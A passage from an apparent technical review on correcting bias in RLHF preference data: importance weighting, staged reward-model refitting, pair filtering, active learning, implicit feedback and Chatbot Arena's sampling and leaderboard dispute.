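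They justify this by imagining that we draw new pairs from the current policy and keep only those already labeled in the dataset. Each labeled pair would then turn up in proportion to that product. Ackermann and colleagues object that the dataset already contains more of whatever the old policy tended to write. The correct weight divides by the old probabilities to undo this. Skipping this division is harmless only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response.

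In the example, WPO gives A–B pairs a weight of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 and pairs with D a weight of 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045. The weighted counts are 20.25, 13.5 and 13.5, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1, so B stays ahead of A.

WPO still has a practical advantage because it doesn't require the old probabilities. Zhou and colleagues used comparisons of responses from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and a developer often can't find out how likely another company's model was to write a given text. They also replaced the raw probabilities, which are tiny for long texts, with per-token averages. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, WPO raised the win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3. These win rates are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

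These gains may not come mainly from correcting the comparison distribution. Weighting by the probability of the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the probability of the preferred response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. Correcting for how common each pair is would require both probabilities. DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses, which probably helps most when the policy is likely to write them.

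### Retraining in stages

An exact correction would require a new reward model after every change to the policy. Ackermann and colleagues approximate this in stages:

1. They fit a reward model to the old comparisons with equal weights and train the policy on 100,000 sampled responses.
2. They compute how likely the current and original policies are to write each old response, and refit the reward model to the same comparisons with the resulting weights.
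3. They continue training with the new reward model. The penalty that kept the policy close to the original model now keeps it close to the policy at the start of the stage. They then repeat the last two steps.

The first test of this used a toy problem in which the policy picks points on a plane. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to match the true reward everywhere. The policy stopped improving early with ordinary training, but three stages with the exact weights brought it close to the optimum.

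The language model experiments used two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering short chatbot requests (AlpacaFarm). A larger reward model, used in place of human raters, labeled 278,496 pairs for training and later evaluated the trained policies. The standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Another baseline, RLP-SPG, has the policy write ten new responses to each prompt and groups them by meaning. If one group is large enough, RLP-SPG treats a response from that group as preferred to one from outside it. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses.

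| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO (GRPO, a similar algorithm, for 6.9B) | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
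| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | – | – | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| Corrected, two stages | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| Corrected, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

Three-stage training beat standard training in every column, by 3 to 28 points. The first column averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a timed comparison on a 1B model, the extra work lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes. WPO beat DPO in three columns and lost in the other three, although Ackermann and colleagues describe its improvement as consistent.

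### How much the weights contribute

The staged method changes the reference point of the penalty as well as the weights. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time and the three-stage method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised PPO's win rate to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the three-stage method's gain. The two-stage method reached 68.6%, about a point more.

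The weights in the language experiments were also close to equal. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. This flattening turns the weight of 600 million into 1.002. If the new policy is only half as likely as the old one to write each token in a pair of 106-token responses, the exact weight is practically zero, but the flattened weight is 0.86. They say that flattening reintroduces some bias but helps when data are limited.

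Stronger weights didn't help. With a power of 0.03 and no limit on the ratios, the pair with the less likely tokens would have a weight of about 0.01. The win rate was then 72.2%, compared with 74.3% for a power of 0.001 and 64.4% for PPO. A more informative test would refit the reward model at each stage with equal weights, but the ablations don't include one. A refitted model may help just because its errors differ from those the policy has already learned to exploit. The toy problem is therefore better evidence for importance weighting than the language experiments, which mainly support training in stages.

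### What the old comparisons cannot provide

Weighting is justified only if the reward model is misspecified. If some θ matches the raters' choices for every pair, the inequality above becomes an equality and weighting only adds noise. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model generally cannot represent the true human reward.

If the only problem is that the reward model is too simple, a bigger network could make the assumption wrong. A bigger network wouldn't help with A, B and D, because no set of scores can match their win rates. The language experiments don't test cases like the second. One model labeled every pair and always chose the response it scored higher, so there was no disagreement between raters for a single score to average over.

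Weighting also can't supply information about responses that the old policy hardly ever wrote. The overlap condition technically holds, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. But suppose the old policy wrote one kind of response once in a million times, and the new policy writes it half the time. The 278,496 training pairs contain 556,992 responses, and more likely than not, none of them would be of that kind. If one did appear, its weight would be huge, and a single label would largely determine the scores of all similar responses.

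### Reward models from another model family

A reward model can also fail with a new policy because of the network the reward model started from. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that tests whether reward models can pick the best of several responses. They then used each of 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models.

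| Reward model built on | Comparisons from | Benchmark score | Best of 16 responses | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | Tulu data | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu and Skywork data | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu data | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork data | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

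The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among 16 responses from the unchanged policy, but of the reward models compared, they gave the worst results in PPO. Malik and colleagues describe them as off-policy, but the source of the compared responses can't explain the whole difference. When trained on the same Tulu comparisons, a Llama-based reward model brought the policy's score to 56.4, while Tulu-based ones brought it to about 60. Importance weights on the comparisons wouldn't correct for a difference between networks.

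The training data may matter too. Among the Tulu-based reward models, those trained only on Skywork data gave the policy 1 to 4 points less than the others, but the Skywork and Tulu data differ in their prompts as well as their responses. In another test, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each tended to rank responses from its own base model, or from that model's family, slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on Tulu comparisons also ranked Tulu's responses higher than those trained on Skywork comparisons did.

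Higher accuracy on the current policy's responses might not be enough either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that a perfectly accurate reward model trained a policy less well than some inaccurate ones, because it gave the policy's responses such similar scores that the policy had little to learn from them.

### Collecting new comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have raters compare responses from the current policy. The developer then doesn't need any probability ratios.

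*Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models trained on pairs of responses written either by the policy itself (a small Qwen model) or by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labeled both sets. Policies trained with these reward models had a win rate of 26.8% with the Qwen pairs and 22.4% with the Gemini pairs. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, they scored 0.304 and 0.280. Combining the data raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned from the Gemini pairs superficial features that GPT-4.1, which was also the final judge, rates highly.

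*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar result for language models trained to judge responses. Each judge learned from responses by a weaker model, a stronger model or the policy itself. The judges trained on another model's responses didn't improve the policy on its tasks. An ordinary held-out test again wouldn't have revealed this problem, because all the judges got better at judging new responses of the kind they had trained on.

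Developers can also keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the researchers alternated between updating the reward model on fresh choices and updating the policy. This worked better than either training on a fixed dataset or updating the policy from fresh choices without a reward model. However, a simulator made the choices, so the experiment avoided the main cost of this approach, paying people for new labels.

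Training on comparisons of the policy's own responses isn't always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO on either each model's own responses or responses from other models. The same automatic rater labeled both sets. The table shows the change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

| Model | Own responses | Other models' responses |
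|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +9.45 points | +3.14 points |
| Zephyr 7B | +5.58 points | +12.65 points |
| Phi-2 2.7B | −1.60 points | +0.16 points |

Zephyr's result reversed in the second round. After a first round on other models' responses, it gained 12.51 points from its own responses and only 3.00 from more responses by other models. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest that a model first needs diverse examples and later benefits more from high-quality ones. Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral did slightly better with other models' responses and Llama 3 with its own. A mixture worked best for both.

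These results don't contradict the argument about reward models, because DPO uses the responses both as evidence of what raters prefer and as text for the policy to imitate. A weak model can learn a lot from a strong model's answers even if the comparisons reveal little about its own mistakes. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that a model's own responses help most on reasoning tasks with a definite answer, while other models' responses help mostly on general tasks.

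Some methods replace the raters with automatic labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) compares the policy's responses from before and after each update. Using only these comparisons made the reward model slightly worse, and the policy did best when the researchers mixed in comparisons labeled by the original reward model. RLP-SPG also labels new responses automatically, and it did worse than plain PPO in three of the four settings where Ackermann and colleagues tried it.

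### Adapting a reward model without new labels

Another approach uses the new policy's responses without labeling them. DIAL, introduced in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), trains a reward model on the old comparisons together with a second network, called a critic. The critic learns to distinguish old responses from new ones using the reward model's internal features. The reward model learns to score the old comparisons correctly while making the features of old and new responses hard to tell apart.

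The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other. Wu and Choudhury give the bound

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) · distance,

where K limits how quickly the reward model's score can change from one text to a similar one. Unlike a probability ratio, this distance remains meaningful when the old and new responses don't overlap at all.

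DIAL works best when the same preferences apply to both sets. Wu and Choudhury trained on English comparisons from Reddit and tested on translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. DIAL raised the average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%, about the same as with training on labels in those languages. When they trained on short fragments of student arguments and tested on full essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores only from 0.508 to 0.556, compared with 0.855 when they trained on labeled essays.

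They also ran a small test of the problem in RLHF. The 227 training prompts were questions that a model should either answer or refuse, such as how to "kill" a computer program. After each round of PPO, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts, averaged over three runs. The test measured only whether the policy correctly complied or refused, so it doesn't show whether the method would work for the many qualities that raters usually judge.

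Matching the features can also go wrong. Suppose half of the old responses and half of the new ones are good, and the rest are bad. The network could make the two sets look identical by giving good new responses the features of bad old ones, and vice versa. The critic could not distinguish the sets, yet the reward model would get the new comparisons backwards. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that their method can find such shortcuts, and suggest using more varied new responses to make them less likely. A developer could detect the error by having people label a small sample of the new pairs.

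## Pairs filtered before or after labelling

Developers rarely train a reward model on every comparison they have. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* but trained their main models on only 26 million. A filter like this can change the learned reward even if suitable policies wrote the responses and every label is honest. Its effect depends mostly on the information it uses to select pairs.

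| What decides | Examples | If one set of scores fits every pair | If no set of scores does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The texts | Removing duplicates, matching length, dropping pairs that a model scores as too close, picking pairs on which models disagree | No bias in large samples, though some scores may be imprecise or undetermined | The new mix of pairs changes the compromise |
| The answer | Dropping ties, weak preferences, pairs on which raters disagree, or labels that a judge model disputes | Biased, unless the filter removes wins for either response at the same rate | Biased, and the mix changes too |
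| Whether anyone answered | Voluntary ratings, clicks, copied text | Biased if people who prefer one of the responses answer more often | The scores also depend on who tends to answer |

### Filters on the texts

A filter that runs before labelling can't depend on the labels, so it doesn't bias a reward model that has the right form. But it can leave gaps in the data. For example, if the filter keeps only pairs in which both responses have the same length, a policy that starts writing longer responses will receive scores that no comparison supports.

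If no set of scores fits every pair, the filter also affects the ranking. In the example with responses A, B and D, the fit ranks A first when A–B pairs are six times as common as each of the other pairs. Suppose the developer drops two-thirds of the A–B pairs because a model rates the two responses as too close to be worth comparing. The ratio falls to two, below the threshold of three, and B ranks first. Selecting pairs on which models disagree could have the opposite effect, because A–B is the most contested pair. Removing near-duplicate responses can also change the ranking, because it changes how common each pair is.

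Some filters that appear to select on the texts actually select on the raters' answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that the longer response wins 56% to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. A developer could respond by showing raters only pairs of equal length, or by keeping pairs of all lengths and deleting a third of the records in which the longer response won. If longer responses had been winning 60% of the time, the deletion would reduce that to 50%. It would also subtract 0.41 from the log-odds of every longer response winning, even where raters preferred it for its useful detail.

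Wang, Donoway and Murfet kept all the pairs and reweighted them instead. They computed the weights from a reward model's losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 14.2 percentage points where the correct response had the plainer style, but fell by 14.0 points where it had the more elaborate one. With weights computed from a finer set of targets, accuracy rose by 10.2 points in the first case and fell by 5.6 in the second. Both sets of weights came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent test. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points with the first set of weights and 4.3 with the second.

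### Filters on the answers

Dropping ties is harmless if raters who prefer either response are equally likely to call a tie. Suppose 60 of 100 raters lean towards A and 40 towards B. If 30% of each group call it a tie, 42 votes for A and 28 for B remain, and A still has 60%. If 40% of A's supporters and 20% of B's call it a tie, 36 votes for A and 32 for B remain, and A's share falls to 53%.

If a filter keeps a share s_A of the records that A won and a share s_B of the records that B won, it adds log(s_A/s_B) to the log-odds of A over B, as in choice-based sampling.

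Developers also filter by how strongly raters prefer a response. Meta's annotators chose one of four levels, from "significantly better" down to a marginal preference. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model trained on pairs from all four levels, with a loss that required a wider gap in score for stronger preferences. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that requiring wider gaps helped less as the data grew, so the developers dropped the requirement and trained the new reward model only on pairs from the top two levels. The report also describes removing easy, low-quality and repetitive samples, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025) says it's unclear whether those filters applied to the reward model's data.

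Weak preferences are hard to predict. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* agreed with 80.7% of the strongest preferences in its own test set but only 54.7% of the weakest. If people split 55 to 45 on a pair, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 55% of their labels. Those labels are still useful because the model needs them to learn that the two responses are close.

Dropping weak preferences can also reverse a majority. Suppose 60 people prefer A, 20 of them strongly, and 40 prefer B, 30 of them strongly. If only the strong preferences are kept, B wins 30 of the 50 comparisons. A developer who cares about average utility might welcome this, since it gives more influence to people with more at stake, but only if everyone uses the scale for preference strength in the same way.

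The *Llama 2* developers applied a stricter filter to their safety data. They excluded every pair in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because they believed people would prefer safer responses. In the remaining data, a safe response always beats an unsafe one. No finite score gap corresponds to a 100% win rate, so the size of the learned gap depends on the other pairs and on when training stops. The filter imposed the preference for safe responses as a rule, and nobody can tell from the remaining labels how many annotators disagreed with it.

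Requiring raters to agree has a more regular effect. If three raters judge each pair independently and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, A's share becomes

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³),

where p is the original share. A share of 60% rises to 77%. The log-odds triple for every pair, so a Bradley-Terry model that fitted the original labels still fits, with scores three times as large. The ranking is right, but the scores push the policy three times as hard unless the developer strengthens the regularization term to match. This filter also keeps 73% of pairs with a 90–10 split and only 28% of those with a 60–40 split, which changes the compromise if no scores fit every pair.

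### When a judge has to agree

Many developers have a language model check the labels and keep only those it agrees with. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and the judge independently prefers A 80% of the time. Both pick A in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases and both pick B in 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. The filter discards the other 44%, so A wins

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 86%

of the comparisons that remain. The raters' log-odds were 0.41 and the judge's were 1.39, and the log-odds in the filtered data are their sum, 1.79. If the raters follow a Bradley-Terry model with scores r and the judge follows one with scores j, the remaining labels follow one with scores r + j. The reward model can fit these labels perfectly, so a good fit won't reveal that it has learned the sum.

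Whether this filtering improves the data depends on what the labels should measure. Suppose that A is factually correct, B is wrong, and the raters and the judge make independent mistakes. Then the raters are right 60% of the time and the judge 80%, but the labels they agree on are right 86% of the time. If the developer instead wants to know which answer people like, the true share for A is 60%, and the filtered labels overstate it. If the judge had preferred B 80% of the time, A would have won only 27% of the remaining comparisons, even though most raters preferred it.

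Judges have distinctive preferences, which a filter adds to the reward. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that three of the four judges it compared favored longer responses, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences.

The effect is strongest when the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, as a reward model does. Every remaining label then matches the judge's verdict, and the raters influence only how often each pair is kept.

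### Evidence that filtering helps

Liu and colleagues also used a reward model as a judge in this way, but first trained it on human-checked labels. In the first stage, people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models labeled similar pairs, with some human-checked examples in their instructions. In the second stage, the researchers trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a public pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either another reward model or the language-model judges.

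The table compares several versions of the first stage, tested on an early version of the dataset, by their average score across reward model benchmarks after eight rounds.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

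Filtering therefore helped, and human guidance accounted for most of the gain. Simply adding data didn't help much. In a separate comparison, reward models trained on the public Tülu 3 and UltraFeedback data averaged 68.7 and 68.8, and one trained on all the public datasets together averaged 68.9.

Many of the original labels seem to have been mistakes, which favors using an agreement filter. When people checked samples from the second stage, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. In another test, the average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators read only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines and fact-checking tools.

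Most reward model benchmarks have synthetic or automatic labels, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so a high average could partly mean that the filter and the benchmarks favour the same kinds of responses. But their final 8B model also scored 77.3 on a benchmark of real human preferences, compared with 69.4 for the best single public dataset. That comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the amount of training data also differed enormously.

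Agreement among several judges offers weaker evidence. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a dataset of grammar corrections in which three language models judged each pair and only pairs with unanimous verdicts were kept. Where human annotators reached a consensus, they agreed with the models on 77.4% of the retained pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The test covered only 100 pairs, and chance could explain a difference of this size. Requiring unanimity also can't remove a preference that all the judges share. In the same test, people chose a rewritten sentence over a more lightly edited one 83.3% of the time, while the judges did so 66.7% of the time.

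Filters on quality can also remove the most useful examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a filter on code fine-tuning data that kept only responses that earlier versions of Llama rated perfect for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell at first, because the filter mostly removed responses to difficult prompts. The developers restored the scores by revising some of those responses until they passed. A similar filter on comparisons could leave a reward model with little evidence about difficult prompts.

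*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a benchmark meant to limit such changes in the mix. Its developers included both close and clear-cut pairs and balanced the selection by length and complexity. But they kept only pairs on which a second judge confirmed the first judge's verdict, so the labels still reflect both judges' preferences.

Developers can also give doubtful pairs less weight instead of deleting them. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena, using a small set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons to decide which votes were useful. On new comparisons of this kind, the loss was 0.578 with learned weights on all the votes and 0.619 with the best method that kept only the highest-rated votes. Both improved on equal weights. When the selection methods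 kept only a small share of the votes, the longer response won more of the remaining comparisons, and the loss rose sharply.

### Choosing the next pair from earlier answers

Labels cost money, so developers often choose pairs they expect to be informative, a practice called active learning. Liu and colleagues retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each human-checked pair that their current reward model got wrong, and fewer for each pair it got right with confidence.

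Such a rule depends on answers, but only on ones already recorded, so the selection of pairs still drops out of the likelihood. If the model is correct and the pairs are varied enough, the estimates still converge to the true scores.

Estimated win rates can be biased in small samples. Suppose A and B are equally good, and a developer stops after one comparison if A wins but makes a second comparison if B wins. A gets all the wins half the time, half the wins a quarter of the time and none a quarter of the time. Its average share is 62.5%, although the true share is 50%. The error disappears when the developer pools the comparisons from many such pairs. Across 1,000 pairs, the A responses win about 750 of roughly 1,500 comparisons, or half.

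Schools use similar methods to rank essays, with teachers comparing two at a time. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, warn that choosing pairs adaptively can bias the estimates and cite evidence that it makes rankings look more reliable than they are. They give a proof that their Bradley-Terry estimates converge if the system chooses some pairs at random.

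If the reward model is misspecified, active learning also changes which compromise it reaches, and more data won't correct this. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that restore the mix in the original pool. If the pool has N records and the developer labels M of them, the m-th record gets the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1),

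where q_m is the probability with which the selection rule picked that record from those still unlabeled. Under uniform selection, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Now suppose that the developer labels 100 of 1,000 pairs. If the first pair was four times as likely to be picked as under uniform selection, its weight is 0.32. If it was half as likely, its weight is 1.90. Plain inverse probability weights would not be right here, because each record leaves the pool once it has a label.

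The weights require every unlabeled pair to have some chance of selection. A rule that always picks the most uncertain pair breaks this condition, but a developer can satisfy it by sometimes picking at random. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights clearly improved a linear regression that was too simple for its data. With neural networks that classified images, the weights made little difference or made the results slightly worse. The weights also restore only the mix of pairs in the unlabeled pool, which earlier filters may have changed.

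### Learning from users who choose to respond

Most chatbot users never rate a response, so the recorded preferences come only from those who choose to give feedback. Suppose 600 users prefer A and 400 prefer B, but only 10% of the first group give feedback, compared with 30% of the second. A then gets 60 votes and B gets 120, so the majority's choice appears to lose by two to one. The developer can't correct this from the votes alone, because they don't show how many of the silent users preferred each response. If some kinds of users respond more often, but within each kind a user's preference between A and B doesn't affect whether they respond, the votes accurately reflect each kind's preferences but overrepresent the kinds that respond more.

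Developers can get more data from what users do, such as copying an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicitRM, a method that uses this data to learn whether a user likes a single response, rather than which of two they prefer. It treats a copy as evidence that the user liked the response, but the absence of a copy is ambiguous. For example, people often copy useful facts but rarely copy casual conversation, even if they enjoy it.

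The method assumes that a copy occurs only if the user likes the response and is also inclined to act. This gives four groups: people who like it and act, like it and don't act, dislike it and would have acted, or dislike it and wouldn't have. Only the first group leaves a copy. One network estimates the probability y that a user likes the response, and another estimates the probability t that they are inclined to act. If there is no copy, the probability that the user liked the response anyway is

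y(1 − t) / (1 − yt).

If y is 0.6 and t is 0.5, this is 0.3/0.7 = 43%. The method then counts the uncopied response as 43% liked and 57% disliked when it updates the first network. It updates the second network in a similar way, recalculates the probabilities and repeats these steps.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But the data determine only the product yt. A copying rate of 30% is equally consistent with y = 0.6 and t = 0.5, with y = 0.5 and t = 0.6, or with y = 0.3 and everyone who likes the response copying it. Swapping the two networks' estimates doesn't change the likelihood. Separating liking from acting therefore requires other information, such as explicit ratings from some users or a known restriction on how each depends on the text.

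The method also assumes that liking and acting are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. This assumption fails if enthusiastic users both like more responses and copy more of them. The researchers acknowledge that accidental copies would also violate the model.

The ImplicitRM paper tested its method by hiding most of the information in three datasets with known ratings. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each method explained. The naive method treats every uncopied response as disliked.

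| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best competing method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Policies trained with ImplicitRM also gave safer answers. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one policy scored 0.926 for safety, compared with 0.838 for the naive method and 0.906 for the best competing method.

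In these simulations, however, every liked response had the same chance of having a recorded copy. The tests therefore show that the method can handle missing copies, but they don't reproduce the difference between factual answers and casual conversation that motivated the method.

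## When weighting works: known probabilities, overlap and large networks

ImplicitRM has to estimate how readily people respond, because nobody controls that. Weighting is more reliable when the people who collect the data also set the probabilities it uses. Even then, the data must cover the comparisons that matter, and the weights must affect what the model learns.

### Chatbot Arena's sampling rule

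Chatbot Arena comes closest to this ideal. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform, not the visitor, picks the two models. So at any given moment, a visitor's tastes can't affect which models they compare.

The site has never shown all pairs equally often. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proposed showing a pair more often when an extra vote would narrow its confidence interval more. In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates to a given precision, while random pairs needed 6,800. The difference was small for Bradley-Terry scores, which needed 16,400 votes under the rule and 17,200 with random pairs.

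To undo the unequal sampling, they choose the scores ξ that minimize

Σₜ ℓₜ(ξ) / P(Aₜ), summing over every vote t.

Aₜ is the pair shown for vote t, P(Aₜ) is the probability of showing that pair, and ℓₜ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The result estimates the scores that would fit best if every pair of models were shown equally often.

When no set of scores fits every pair, an unweighted fit gives more influence to the pairs that the site shows most (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). Otherwise, the weights affect only precision.

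The weighted ranking still depends on which models the site lists, because near-identical versions of a model can change it just as near-duplicate responses can. The operators still have to choose what to estimate, even though known probabilities let them estimate it accurately.

### The dispute over unequal sampling

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Cohere, examined data from about 2 million comparisons on Arena's model-comparison site, where Cohere enters its own models. In early 2025, the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that the site was not following its published sampling rule. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience.

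Weighting can correct for these unequal rates, at some cost in precision. It can't correct for two other practices that Singh and colleagues criticized.

Companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and use the scores to choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If a company tested 27 identical models, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±21 points, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

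Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. As many new votes as old ones would indeed halve the part due to luck. In September 2025 the site began marking the scores of models tested this way as preliminary until they had received enough votes after release.

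The other practice is retiring models, which breaks positivity. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

Their simulation shows why retiring a model matters when the mix of tasks is also changing. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If the first half of the votes concerned only the first kind and the second half only the second, B would win 55% of its comparisons with D overall. If the site retires D halfway through, the data include only the comparisons on the first kind of task, where B wins 90% of the time. Giving those votes more weight can't replace the missing comparisons on the second kind. In the simulation itself, where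 the mix of tasks shifted gradually, retiring D changed the ranking of the four models.

Changing prompts can bias the results even if no model retires. Suppose the site showed one pair mostly in 2023 and another mostly in 2025. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its overall frequency gives the two pairs equal influence, but their results still reflect prompts from different years. Correcting this would require knowing each pair's probability of being shown at each date, and that probability would always have to be above zero.

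### What the site does now

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has since July 2025 used an improved scheme that weights votes in inverse proportion to how often each comparison appears. The confidence intervals became wider, so more models now tie.

In its April policy, Arena (2026) says that public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments such as extra appearances for new and leading models. It also says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site sets these chances. The unbiasedness claim is right for the equal-pairs target if the mix of prompts and voters stays the same and every pair keeps appearing, but it doesn't follow for models that were retired before the prompts changed.

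Outsiders can check only part of this. LMArena, as the company was then called, published the code that computes the rankings. In an earlier version of its policy, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, but it now promises to release only a fraction of the data.

Users' own choices entered Arena's data in May 2026, when the site began turning 10% of ordinary chats, in which people talk to one model, into comparisons between two random models. Arena found that people then favored models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, as well as the answer on the left. It corrects for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model, which is regression rather than weighting. It also leaves out these comparisons when the user skips the vote, which carries the same risk as dropping ties.

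Weighting pairs does not change who votes or what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expected the site's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that these users' prompts might not reflect how people use language models at work. A company could weight the votes by topic or language to match its own customers, but only for characteristics the site records.

### Why weights for text grow so large

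Chatbot Arena has a limited number of models, so each pair can come up many times. Weights for individual responses are much harder to use. A developer can calculate exactly how likely its own model was to write a text. In principle a language model gives every text a positive probability, but many systems discard the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some texts impossible. Even when every probability is positive, the weight for a response is a product of one ratio per token, so it can become very large or very small.

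Suppose a new policy is 2% more likely than the old one to write each token in two responses of 200 tokens each. The pair's weight is

1.02⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2,755.

One such pair would count as much as 2,755 pairs with a weight of 1. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. This formula gave the figure of 480 for the 600 people who saw only a cat and a dog.

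Differences between policies do less harm if they vary randomly from token to token, because many of them cancel out. If the log weights are normally distributed with variance s², the effective share of the data is exp(−s²). For two 200-token responses with independent differences, s² is 400 times the variance per token. The table applies this to 278,496 pairs, the number Ackermann and colleagues used.

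| Typical difference per token | Effective share of the data | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 237,000 |
| 5% | 37% | 102,000 |
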